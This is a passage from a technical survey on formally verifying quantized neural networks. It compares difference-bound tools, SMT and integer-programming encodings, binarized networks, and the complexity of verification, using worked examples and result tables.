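| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The third column counts the real-number proofs that quantization made false. Many of the 61 failures at 6 bits probably occur because that version is less accurate overall. It misclassifies 27% of the unperturbed images, compared with 5% for the original. But one proof still fails at 10 bits, even though that version is slightly more accurate than the original.

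Some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10, and others were robust at 8 bits but not at 7. So checking the original network, or a version with a different bit width, can't establish whether a quantized network is robust. Counterexamples don't reliably carry over either. Of those Reluplex found for the original network, 20% failed to fool the 9-bit and 10-bit versions. Attacking the quantized network directly is a better test, but a gradient attack designed for quantized networks missed about a tenth of the attackable images at 7 bits.

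Quantization can affect properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed how far the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. It could change by at most 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, but by up to 22 at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this increase.

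These experiments are small by today's standards. The median check took 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10. Those times depended on a formula that added the terms in a balanced tree instead of one after another, which is possible because integer sums are exact in any order. Without the tree, Boolector exceeded its 16-hour limit on every version above 6 bits. A convolutional network with 2,238 neurons was feasible to check only at 6 bits. In the same year, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) reported exact checks up to a thousand times faster, and *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a further improvement. Faster solvers don't change the finding, because it already follows from a network with four hidden neurons.

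### Propagating the difference

An engineer with a real-number proof may not have to verify the quantized network from scratch. The proof carries over if the original network's smallest margin, m, exceeds E, the most that quantization can lower the margin. This is the same test as with floating-point deviation bounds, but E is usually much larger for quantization because it includes the rounding of the weights.

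One way to find E is to compute a range for each network's output and subtract the original's range from the quantized one's, but this gives a loose bound. For the two-weight neuron with a step of 1/64, the original output lies in [0.04, 0.14] and the quantized output in about [0.034, 0.134], so subtracting puts the difference between −0.106 and 0.094. The possible drop of 0.106 is more than the margin of 0.04, so this bound can't show that the proof carries over. The bound is loose because the subtraction compares the two networks at different inputs, taking the quantized output at (0.8, 1) and the original output at (1, 0.8).

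It is better to subtract the two formulas first, using the same symbols for the inputs:

(0.296875 − 0.3)x₁ + (−0.203125 + 0.2)x₂ = −0.003125(x₁ + x₂)

In the region this lies between −0.00625 and −0.005, so the quantized output is at least 0.04 − 0.00625, or about 0.034, and the proof survives. For a single neuron, we could have gotten a lower bound directly from the quantized range. In a deep network that range may be far too wide, but a strong real-number verifier can still provide a good m.

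To continue through the layers, let w and x be a weight and an activation in the original network, and ŵ and x̂ their quantized counterparts, written as real numbers. Then

ŵx̂ − wx = ŵ(x̂ − x) + (ŵ − w)x

The first term passes on the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of rounding this weight. The verifier sums these terms over all the neuron's inputs, then adds the change in the bias and half a step for rounding the result. In the example, half a step is 1/128, which raises the possible drop to about 0.014, still below 0.04.

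*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) automates this calculation. Its rules for activations must compare a ReLU, which has no upper limit, with a quantized neuron that clamps at both ends. If both neurons stay in their linear ranges, the difference passes through unchanged. But an 8-bit activation with six fractional bits cannot exceed 255/64, or about 3.98, so if the original activation reaches 5, clamping alone creates a difference of about 1.

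QEBVerif can propagate differences with plain intervals or symbolically. The symbolic mode follows DeepPoly and keeps linear bounds on both networks in terms of the same inputs, so most of each coefficient cancels in the subtraction. If neither mode proves the required limit, the tool encodes both networks exactly in a single MILP and searches for an input on which they differ by more than that limit.

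### How tight the bounds are

Zhang and colleagues tested five MNIST networks on 30 images each, with every pixel free to change by three brightness levels. For each image they tried to prove that the predicted class's score changes by less than 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives 150 tasks per network. These are the results at 8 bits, before any MILP solving:

| Hidden layers | Average width, separate ranges | Average width, symbolic difference | Tasks proved, separate ranges | Tasks proved, symbolic difference | Time per task, symbolic |
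|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 7.95 | 1.02 | 64 | 136 | 1.4 s |
| 2 of 100 | 24.58 | 2.14 | 0 | 108 | 2.8 s |
| 3 of 100 | 55.42 | 3.48 | 0 | 86 | 4.6 s |
| 2 of 512 | 32.43 | 2.39 | 1 | 128 | 21 s |
| 4 of 1,024 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 0 | 27 | 274 s |

The largest network has 4,890 neurons and almost four million parameters. At 4 bits, the symbolic widths are three to eight times as large, and the tool proved only one task on that network.

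Propagating the difference can give wider bounds than computing separate ranges. On one ACAS Xu network at 4 bits, with a radius of 3 input steps, separate ranges gave an average width of 0.70 and the symbolic mode gave 146. The symbolic bounds add a large rounding error in each of the six hidden layers, and later layers magnify it, whereas clamping limits the separate range of every quantized neuron. A verifier can run both methods and keep the narrower result.

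MILP solving settles many of the remaining cases. On the ACAS Xu network and the four smaller MNIST networks, symbolic propagation alone proved 60% of the tasks. Adding MILP solving, with up to an hour per task, raised the verified share to 86%. Giving the solver the difference bounds for the hidden neurons as extra constraints raised it to 89%.

These results bound only the predicted class's score, so they can't be compared directly with a margin. If each of two scores can move by half the width in either direction, the margin between them can move by the full width, which is about 1 for the smallest network in the table and 6 for the largest. Appending a layer that computes the margins and bounding the difference there would give a somewhat tighter limit. The tool calculates in float32 and relies on the Gurobi solver, so its proofs are subject to the same rounding and tolerance errors as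 those of other verifiers.

### Zonotopes

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses zonotopes, the sums of shared unknowns that DeepZ is based on. It treats rounding and clamping as one operation, so each neuron needs one new unknown instead of two. A slower version adds linear constraints that exclude impossible activations, then solves one linear program for each output's lower bound and another for its upper bound.

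They compared both versions with QEBVerif's symbolic mode on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, around a single input point. The table gives the average width of the error range, with the average time in brackets.

| Radius in input steps | QEBVerif, symbolic | Zonotope with constraints | Plain zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 (422 ms) | 1.4 (94 ms) | 2.3 (1 ms) |
| 6 | 14.9 (485 ms) | 4.7 (170 ms) | 7.7 (1 ms) |
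| 13 | 74 (611 ms) | 112 (413 ms) | 175 (3 ms) |
| 19 | 194 (641 ms) | 327 (541 ms) | 512 (1 ms) |
| 26 | 435 (660 ms) | 706 (691 ms) | 1,108 (3 ms) |

The constrained version is tighter on average at the two smallest radii, mainly because it is much tighter at 6 bits. At 10 bits and radius 6, QEBVerif is already slightly tighter. Even the average width of 1.4 is too wide to prove the loosest limit that Zhang and colleagues tried on ACAS Xu, which was 0.4 in either direction. But widths vary greatly between networks and inputs. On the network that Zhang and colleagues used, the symbolic width at 8 bits and radius 3 was only 0.01.

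The zonotope method analyses the two networks separately and then subtracts the results. Debbas and colleagues also tried giving both networks the same input unknowns, but the average width hardly changed, presumably because each network still adds its own unknowns at every layer, and these can't cancel. At radius 19, changing the number of bits changes the zonotope widths by less than 0.3%. When a bound barely depends on the number of bits, its width comes mostly from the looseness of the analysis, so adding bits won't make the proof succeed. A smaller region or a different method may help.

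### What a difference bound certifies

If E is below m and both calculations are sound, the quantized network has the property on every input it can receive from the region. This holds only for the rounding rule and scales used in the analysis. Zhang and colleagues round to the nearest integer, while Giacobbe and colleagues truncate towards zero, which can introduce an error of up to a full step per neuron instead of half a step. QEBVerif also assumes that every scale is a power of two, so the analysis needs an additional error term for a chip that approximates other scales with a multiplication and a shift.

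If the difference bound E is at least m, the comparison doesn't show whether the quantized network is correct. Before attempting a tighter analysis, an engineer can run both networks on sample inputs from the region. If the margin falls by m or more on any of them, no valid difference bound can be below m. The quantized network may still be correct, because its margin may fall most where the original's was well above m, but proving this requires verifying the quantized network directly.

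### Choosing the bit widths

The same reasoning can guide quantization from the start. *CEG4N* (2022) looks for the fewest bits per layer that make the quantized network agree with the original on a list of test inputs. A verifier then checks whether the two networks always choose the same class. If they don't, CEG4N adds the verifier's counterexample to the list and searches again. Proving that the networks agree takes a lot of computation, so Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) divide the work among parallel processes in *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*.

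In *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) work backwards from the property instead. Their tool, Quadapter, computes for each layer a set of values from which the rest of the network still gives an acceptable output. It then chooses the smallest bit width that keeps the layer's quantized values inside this set. Finding the exact set is hard, so the tool uses MILP to find a smaller set within it. As a result, it may use more bits than necessary, but the proof still holds.

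Suppose the layers after the two-weight neuron need its output to be above 0.02. A step of 1/4 fails, but a step of 1/2, the coarsest option, passes because it keeps the output at 0.4 or more. It also sets the second weight to zero, so the neuron no longer responds to x₂. A certified bit width guarantees only the stated property in the stated region, so the engineer still has to measure accuracy.

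Quadapter can preserve robustness and the absence of backdoors (hidden patterns that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer). The MNIST and Fashion MNIST test networks had two to six hidden layers of 100 to 512 neurons, and their accuracy generally fell only slightly. To handle larger networks, *ARQ* (2024) uses randomized smoothing to guide the choice of bit widths. Its guarantee is therefore probabilistic and applies to the smoothed classifier.

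### FP8 and 4-bit weights

Difference bounds can verify networks quantized to 4-bit integers, but only small ReLU networks. QEBVerif proved 88 of its 150 tasks at 4 bits on the MNIST network with one hidden layer, without MILP solving. Language models with 4-bit weights have billions of parameters, typically keep their activations in 16-bit floating point, and use attention and normalization layers that these tools don't handle. The formula for the difference still applies to their weights, since ŵ − w is known for any storage format, but it is hard to keep the bound from exceeding every margin after so many layers.

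FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, also breaks the assumption that all steps are equal. In its more precise common version, numbers are 1/8 apart just above 1 but 8 apart just above 64. So the half-step allowance must grow with the activation, up to about 6% of its value at each rounding. QEBVerif, the zonotope method and the experiments by Giacobbe and colleagues all use evenly spaced fixed-point numbers, so their results don't carry over to FP8.

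## Verifying a quantized network exactly

If no bound on the difference between the original and quantized networks is tight enough, an engineer can verify the quantized network directly. When a network runs entirely in integers, the verifier's model of it can be exact. Integer products and sums have no rounding error, and the only other steps to reproduce are the rescaling and clamping of each neuron's sum.

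### One layer in integers

Take one neuron of a ReLU layer, with 8-bit inputs xᵢ and weights wᵢ. Let Zx, Zw and Zy be the zero points of the inputs, weights and output, and let B be the bias, a 32-bit integer. The hardware computes

A = B + Σ (wᵢ − Zw)(xᵢ − Zx)

q = Zy + round(M·A)

y = min(127, max(Zy, q))

A is the value in the wide accumulator. M is the weight scale times the input scale, divided by the output scale, which was 0.0025 in the first section's example. As in that example, clamping also performs the ReLU. A final layer without a ReLU uses −128 instead of Zy as the lower limit.

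The word "round" needs a precise definition, including a rule for ties. Suppose that ties go up and M is 1/2^k. Then r = round(A/2^k) is the only integer that satisfies

2^k·r ≤ A + 2^(k−1) ≤ 2^k·r + 2^k − 1

Each value of r covers a block of 2^k consecutive integers, and the blocks neither overlap nor leave gaps. If the chip approximates M by m/2^k, the same inequalities hold with mA in place of A.

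### Encoding the two-weight neuron

At a step of 1/4, the neuron 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂ from the previous section has the weights 0.25 and −0.25. Suppose its inputs and output are also whole numbers of quarters, X₁, X₂ and z. With a = X₁ − X₂, the output z is a/4 rounded to the nearest integer:

4z ≤ a + 2 ≤ 4z + 3

Let X₁ range from 4 to 7 and X₂ from 0 to X₁, which gives 26 pairs. The real output is positive for all of them, because x₂ never exceeds x₁ and so the output is at least 0.1x₁. To check whether the quantized output is also positive, a verifier adds the constraint z ≤ 0 and searches for an integer solution. One solution is X₁ = X₂ = 4 with z = 0, so the quantized output is not always positive.

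| a | Pairs | a/4 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | 11 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 1 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 | 1.5 or 1.75 | 2 |

The output is 0 at eight of the 26 pairs. At four of them, rounding the weights has already made the sum zero. At the other four, the sum is positive but the output rounds to 0.

The same constraints imply that z is never negative. Because z is an integer, a negative z would be at most −1. Then a + 2 would also be at most −1, which is impossible because a is at least 0. A solver that first treats z as a real number only gets the bound z ≥ −0.25, so it has to branch or round the bound up to 0.

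A program could try all 26 pairs. If each pixel of an MNIST image can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are about 10^374 inputs, so verifiers need a solver.

### Bit-vector solvers

A bit-vector SMT solver represents each integer by its bits, as in the exact verification of floating-point code, but the circuits are much simpler because they don't have to align exponents or normalize results. Henzinger and colleagues start from the formula of Giacobbe and colleagues and use interval analysis to shrink it in two ways. Their third technique is to look for repeated work in the multiplications.

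- **Dead branches.** Clamping has three possible outcomes: the lower limit, the upper limit or the value itself. If the interval shows that a sum never reaches one of the limits, the formula can omit that case.
- **Narrower numbers.** A sum of n products of k-bit numbers can need 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits, or about 23 bits for 784 inputs at 6 bits. If the interval shows that the sum stays between −500 and 900, then 11 bits are enough.
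- **Shared products.** If one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the formula computes 3x once and shifts it left by one bit to get 6x.

They tested robustness on a 6-bit MNIST classifier, with radii of one to four brightness levels. Switching off one part at a time gave these results:

| Version | Tasks solved, of 391 | Total time on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 318 | 7.9 hours |
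| Without shared products | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Without narrower numbers | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Without dead-branch removal | 88 | 83.2 hours |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |

Almost all the improvement comes from removing dead branches. The other two techniques each allow only two or three more tasks to be solved and don't reduce the total time. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that these two techniques create extra dependencies between variables, which hinder the quick local search that the solver, Boolector, tries first.

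The same SAT solver, CaDiCaL, solved 115 of the 391 tasks with the older formula. The median time on solved tasks fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a factor of about 560. The claimed speed-up of three orders of magnitude is relative to a median of 8,803 seconds for the older formula with a different SAT solver. These medians cover different sets of tasks, so the ratios are only rough.

### Integer programming

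Integer linear programming works with whole numbers and linear constraints instead of bits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, use one binary variable for each value that a neuron can output. If the two-weight neuron ends in a ReLU, it can output 0, 1 or 2 quarters, so it needs v₀, v₁ and v₂:

v₀ + v₁ + v₂ = 1

z = v₁ + 2v₂

−0.75v₀ + 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ ≤ a/4 < 0.5v₀ + 1.5v₁ + 2v₂

Exactly one variable is 1, and it selects both the output and the matching range of a/4. For example, if v₁ = 1, then z = 1 and a/4 lies in [0.5, 1.5). The limits −0.75 and 2 come from interval analysis, which treats X₁ and X₂ as independent and bounds a between −3 and 7. Without that analysis, a neuron with a 6-bit output would need 64 binary variables. Larger input regions widen the intervals, so the analysis removes fewer variables.

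Mistry and colleagues round down with two inequalities, t − c ≤ z ≤ t, instead of listing the possible outputs. Here t is the rescaled sum, z is an integer and c is a constant slightly below 1. They then clamp z with a minimum and a maximum, each of which needs a binary variable, so the number of variables doesn't grow with the bit width. They report that solving times stay fairly stable from 4 to 16 bits, whereas the bit-vector method they compared it with timed out on every format above 4 bits.

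Zhang and colleagues ran QVIP and the tool by Henzinger and colleagues on the same 6-bit networks and inputs. Each task had a two-hour limit and one processor thread. The table adds up the results for radii of one to four brightness levels, with task counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Network (hidden neurons) | Tasks | Solved by SMT | Solved by QVIP | SMT time on the tasks it solved | QVIP time on those tasks |
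|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (64) | 391 | 315 | 391 | 8,555 s | 14 s |
| MNIST (100) | 393 | 108 | 366 | 6,996 s | 57 s |
| MNIST (64 and 32) | 196 | 24 | 122 | 24,142 s | 50 s |
| Fashion MNIST (64) | 264 | 193 | 263 | 9,685 s | 24 s |

QVIP was between 120 and 630 times faster on the tasks that both tools solved. The networks in the first and last rows came from Henzinger and colleagues, who describe theirs as having two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons. QVIP's different description of these networks is probably correct, because the SMT tool did far worse on the network in the third row, which has both layers.

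Mistry and colleagues also used the two supplied networks and solved all 800 tasks in under 6 seconds on average. But they rounded down and gave every value two fractional bits, while QVIP rounds to nearest and takes 8-bit inputs. The two tools may therefore have verified different integer functions built from the same weights. Mistry and colleagues also overstate how often the SMT tool failed. They report 82 and 206 timeouts, which is 400 minus the number of tasks solved in each case. Henzinger and colleagues had checked only 391 and 264 images, so the correct numbers are 73 and 70.

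A bit-vector encoding can outperform integer programming. On 180 ACAS Xu properties at 8 bits, Mistry and colleagues' integer-programming method timed out on 40 with one thread and 20 with eight, while a bit-vector encoding timed out on only 5. They suspect that the single-threaded solver got stuck in an unproductive part of the search, since running eight differently configured solvers at once halved the timeouts.

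### Adding bounds and attacks

Running a complete solver wastes time when a simpler method can settle the task, so Huang and colleagues combine three methods in a tool called EQV. A gradient attack looks for counterexamples, bound propagation tries to prove the property, and integer programming handles the remaining tasks, using the computed bounds to simplify its constraints.

Rounding is an obstacle for the attack because a staircase has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives no direction. EQV rounds normally when it computes the outputs, but treats rounding as y = x when it computes the gradient. For bound propagation, it allows half a step of error for each rounding and writes clamping to [l, h] as two ReLU-like operations:

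clamp(x) = h − max(0, h − max(x, l))

This lets EQV reuse the linear bounds that Marabou already computes for ReLU networks.

Adding bounds helps at small radii, and adding the attack helps at large ones. On a small convolutional network at radius 4, bounds reduced five-minute timeouts from 94 to 0 in 100 tasks. On a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons at radius 16, bounds left the number of timeouts at 99, but adding the attack reduced it to 50. Tasks are hardest near the largest radius at which an image is still robust, because the bounds there are too loose to prove robustness and counterexamples are rare or don't exist.

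EQV had far fewer timeouts than QVIP, but the networks compared had the same architecture but different weights and quantization schemes, so Huang and colleagues offer the comparison only for reference. The following results on 8-bit networks indicate what sizes are feasible. The rows for Mistry and colleagues and for EQV aren't directly comparable because the input regions differ.

| Tool | Network (hidden layers) | Radius | Tasks solved | Time limit |
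|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistry and colleagues, 8 threads | MNIST, 10 of 10 neurons | – | 100 of 100 | 1 hour |
| Mistry and colleagues, 8 threads | MNIST, 2 of 256 | – | 100 of 100 | 1 hour |
| Huang and colleagues | MNIST, 2 of 256 | 4 | 92 of 100 | 30 minutes |
| Huang and colleagues | MNIST, 2 of 256 | 8 | 49 of 100 | 30 minutes |
| Huang and colleagues | MNIST, 2 of 512 | 4 | 89 of 100 | 30 minutes |
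| Huang and colleagues | MNIST, 2 of 512 | 8 | 18 of 100 | 30 minutes |

More computing power helps EQV only slightly. Running its bound propagation and integer programming on 20 threads brought an improvement of less than 10%.

Progress on exact solvers for multi-bit networks seems to have slowed since then. Debbas and colleagues (2026) still describe exact methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale, and bound the quantization error instead. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) studies how hard the verification problem is, and includes the number format and rounding mode in the problem's definition.

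### Exact constraints in an inexact solver

The integer programming solver computes in floating point, so an exact encoding doesn't guarantee an exact answer. The encoding has to allow for this carefully, as the constant c in the rounding constraints of Mistry and colleagues illustrates. When t = a/4, its fractional part can be as large as 0.75, so c must be at least 0.75. At a = 7, t is 1.75 and the constraints give 1 ≤ z ≤ 1.75, so z = 1. With c = 0.5, they would give 1.25 ≤ z ≤ 1.75, which no integer satisfies. The solver would then discard every input with a = 7, including any counterexample among them, and could falsely certify the network.

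If c is too close to 1, the opposite error occurs. Mistry and colleagues recommend c = 1 − 2^(−2B) for B-bit numbers. At 8 bits, c is 1.5 × 10^-5 below 1, which is more than the violation of 10^-6 that their solver, Gurobi, normally tolerates. At 16 bits, the gap is only 2 × 10^-10, so when t is a whole number, the solver may accept t − 1 as well as t. The extra value can't hide a counterexample, but it can cause a false alarm, which an engineer can detect by replaying the input on the integer network.

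Writing the constraints in whole numbers helps because a wrong integer z in 4z ≤ a + 2 ≤ 4z + 3 violates one of the inequalities by at least 1. This advantage disappears if the chip uses a 31-bit multiplier, because Gurobi's default settings let an integer variable be off by 10^-5, and a coefficient of 2^31 turns this into an error of over 20,000.

Even with good constraints, Gurobi may wrongly discard a branch because of its own rounding, just as it may when verifying a real-number network. A bit-vector solver doesn't have this problem because it works only with bits. Avoiding this error can justify the solver's longer running time in a safety case.

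### Binarized networks

Binarized networks restrict both weights and activations to −1 and +1. The product of an input and its weight is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ, so a neuron's weighted sum can be computed by counting matches. With five inputs and c matches, the sum is c − (5 − c) = 2c − 5.

Such a network usually scales and shifts each sum by real-number parameters before taking its sign. Suppose this amounts to checking whether the sum is at least 0.7. The sum of five terms is always odd, so the condition is the same as a sum of at least 1, or c ≥ 3. The neuron now compares a count with a whole number, so there is no rounding error. This holds on the device only if the engineer computes the threshold exactly, the device uses the same whole-number threshold, and the inputs are also discrete.

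A SAT solver decides whether a formula over true and false values has a solution, so it suits these networks well. But standard SAT formulas consist of clauses, and writing "at least 3 of 5" directly takes 10 clauses. "At least 50 of 100" takes about 10^29, so encodings add variables to do the counting, and these variables slow the solver down.

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard present EEV, which includes a SAT solver that handles such counts directly. For "at least 3 of 5", the solver marks the neuron as +1 once three agreements are certain and as −1 once three disagreements are certain. They also train networks to suit the solver, with low thresholds and many zero weights spread evenly across the layers. They report verifying binarized networks hundreds to thousands of times faster than real-valued ones with the same architecture, with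 comparable verified accuracy in most cases.

Huang and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that binarized networks are even harder to verify than real-valued ones, but that describes the methods before EEV. The main limitation now is that binarized networks aren't very common in practice, as Henzinger and colleagues note.

### When the model differs from the running network

An exact proof applies only if the model performs the same integer operations as the deployed software. The most likely difference is the rounding rule. On the 26 pairs of the two-weight neuron, three common rules give quite different results:

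| Rounding of a/4 | Verifiers that use it | Pairs with output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| To nearest, ties up | Zhang and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | 8 |
| To nearest, ties to even | Debbas and colleagues | 12 |
| Down | Mistry and colleagues; Henzinger and colleagues | 16 |

Henzinger and colleagues describe their rule as rounding to the nearest value, but their formula rounds down. Huang and colleagues claim that EQV precisely captures PyTorch's quantization scheme, but EQV rounds ties up, while PyTorch's standard rounding function rounds them to the nearest even integer. A quantized layer may follow either rule, depending on the library that runs it. Ties are rare if M is an arbitrary number, but if M is 1/4, one accumulator value in four is a tie.

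The multiplier can also differ. In the first section's example, the chip replaced M = 0.0025 with 164/2^16, which is about 0.1% larger. For the inputs 2.15 and 0.03, the accumulator holds 215 × 100 − 3 × 40 = 21,380. The exact multiplier gives 53.45, which rounds to 53, but the chip's multiplier gives 53.502, which rounds to 54. Some integer routines round twice, once after the multiplication and once after the shift, which can cause another difference of one step. The bias also needs checking, because EQV's published formula adds it after rescaling, whereas integer hardware normally adds it in the accumulator.

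An engineer can test the rescaling step exhaustively because, for a given neuron, its output depends only on the accumulator value. Trying every 32-bit value takes under a minute, as it does for a float32 activation function. Interval analysis usually shows that far fewer values can occur.

On most hardware, an integer that overflows wraps around to the other end of its range. Mistry and colleagues model clamping instead, because wrap-around is difficult to express in MILP. The difference matters for chips with narrow accumulators. For example, a 16-bit accumulator stores the sum of three products of 127 × 127 as −17,149 instead of 48,387. To justify ignoring overflow, a verifier can multiply the absolute value of each weight by the largest possible input, add these products and the absolute value of the bias, and check that the total fits in the accumulator. The clamping range must also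 be right. The worked examples by Mistry and colleagues clamp 8-bit numbers to between −256 and 255, although their general formula gives −128 to 127. A proof that used the wider range would miss any error that clamping at 127 causes.

Deployed networks often leave some operations in floating point. Converting the final 8-bit scores to floating point is harmless if all classes share one positive scale, because the scores keep their order. But the integer model can't reproduce the rounding in a floating-point normalization layer in the middle of the network, so the verifier needs a bound on that layer's deviation and has to pass the resulting range of integers to the next layer.

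Preprocessing can also change the input region. If the software divides 8-bit pixels by 255 and quantizes them with scale 0.01, brightness levels 100, 101 and 102 become 39, 40 and 40. Raising a pixel by one brightness level may therefore raise the network's input by one step or not at all. Because rounding preserves order, a verifier can safely quantize the two ends of each pixel's range and include every integer between them.

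**Floating-point activations.** When only the weights are quantized, as in many language models, the software converts them back to floating point before multiplying, so the order of additions matters again. If three weights equal 1 and the activations are 2,048, 1 and 1, an integer model gives 2,050. Adding from left to right in float16 gives 2,048, although float16 can represent 2,050. Verifying such a network therefore requires the methods for floating-point execution, applied to the converted weights.

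Other software also quantizes the activations but recomputes their scale for each input, typically from the largest activation. M then varies with the input, whereas all the encodings described here treat it as a constant.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

Engineers can also make verification easier with quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues trained MNIST networks this way at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. Accuracy stayed between 96.8% and 97.6%, but robustness improved greatly with more bits. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing the bit width, even when training accounts for quantization. In networks quantized after training, by contrast, an extra bit can reduce robustness.

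In *Quantization-Aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2023) propagate intervals through the quantized network during training and adjust the weights to improve the worst margin those intervals allow. Intervals are easy to propagate through rounding and clamping because both preserve order. For the two-weight neuron with a ReLU, the range from −3 to 7 for a becomes a range from 0 to 2 for z. As in EQV's attack, they treat rounding as y = x when calculating gradients.

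After training, the same intervals can often prove robustness in one pass on a GPU. If they can't, the verifier splits the input region and tries again on each part. A quantized input has finitely many values, so the splitting eventually reaches single inputs, which the verifier can check by running the network. This makes the method complete without the slow SMT and integer programming solvers. But a region can contain up to 10^374 inputs, so the method is practical only if few splits are needed. Training with the intervals makes that more likely, whereas a network trained only for accuracy usually has intervals far too wide for the method to work.

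## Estimating how hard exact verification is

Exact verifiers for quantized and floating-point networks handle much smaller networks than real-number verifiers do. Either the solvers are less mature or the problem is harder. Complexity theory can partly distinguish these explanations because it describes how worst-case work grows with the length of a problem's description.

The problem here is to decide whether a network has a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies one set of conditions and gives an output that satisfies another (the negated property). Three complexity classes matter:

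- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than some fixed power of the description's length.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with that much memory, however long it takes.
- NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proof and the checking time may be exponentially long.

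NP lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside NEXPTIME. A problem is hard for a class if an efficient program can translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. No algorithm solves an NP-complete problem efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Most researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved it.

If the question is whether a network can violate a property, a counterexample is a short proof that the answer is "yes". Certifying the network means establishing that the answer is "no", and most researchers believe that some "no" answers have no short proof.

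### Exact real arithmetic

Katz and colleagues argued that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks over the reals with linear conditions. The result is right, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proofs of both NP membership and NP-hardness.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guess an input and run the network on it. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they didn't show that if a counterexample exists, a short one does too. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. The network and the conditions then form one linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has a short one, and that solution gives a short counterexample. The argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If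 a network has only 10 of them, solving 1,024 linear programs is enough to verify it, however many inputs it has.

The hardness proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, small pieces of network called gadgets compute the logic:

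not a = 1 − a

a or b or c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The network adds up the clause outputs. With m clauses, the total is m exactly when every clause is satisfied, so finding an input with output m solves the 3-SAT problem.

However, the inputs are real numbers and need not be 0 or 1. If every input is 1/2, every negated input is also 1/2, and each clause outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1. Even a contradictory formula would then seem satisfiable. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with the gadget ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), whose output must stay between 0 and ε. But the gadget outputs 0 at x = 1/2, so it excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange use ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues later repaired their gadget, but their extended paper still had the gap about the length of inputs, according to *Reachability Is NP-Complete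 Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

The problem is NP-hard even for some simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases all come from three values: one negative, one zero and one positive. So restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1 doesn't make verification easy.

### Networks that are already quantized

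Guessing an input works for a quantized network. An input to an 8-bit network with 784 inputs has 6,272 bits, and running the network on it is quick, so any counterexample is a short proof that the property fails. The conditions don't have to be linear, as long as a program can evaluate them quickly. For example, they can be bit-vector formulas, which combine the bits of numbers with "and", "or" and "not" and test whether the results are equal.

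*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, preprint, May 2026) proves that the verification problem is NP-complete for already quantized networks, under either linear or bit-vector conditions. Its definition of "quantized" includes floating-point formats, so the result also covers a float32 network with a fixed order of operations. If the machine can add in any order, the guessed counterexample can include the order, so the search for a counterexample stays in NP, even though finding the extreme result of a single sum may be NP-hard.

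The 3-SAT proof carries over because its gadgets need only the constants 0, 1/2 and 1, which almost every format can represent. An 8-bit activation can't hold a count of hundreds of satisfied clauses, but the network can combine the clause outputs in pairs with ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only if a and b are both 1.

### Where PSPACE comes from

Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifying quantized networks with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. They concluded that quantized networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, and that this partly explains why the solvers are slow.

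The proof starts from logical formulas with "for every" and "there is". For example, if a and b can each be 0 or 1, "for every a there is a b that differs from a" is true, but "there is a b that differs from every a" is false. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The proof packs all the cases into long numbers, with one bit for each case. Since a is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, its number is 01. The solver can choose b = 10, and a single bitwise comparison confirms that a and b differ in both cases. If b comes first in the formula, it can't depend on a, so both its bits must be the same, and neither 00 nor 11 differs from 01 in both positions.

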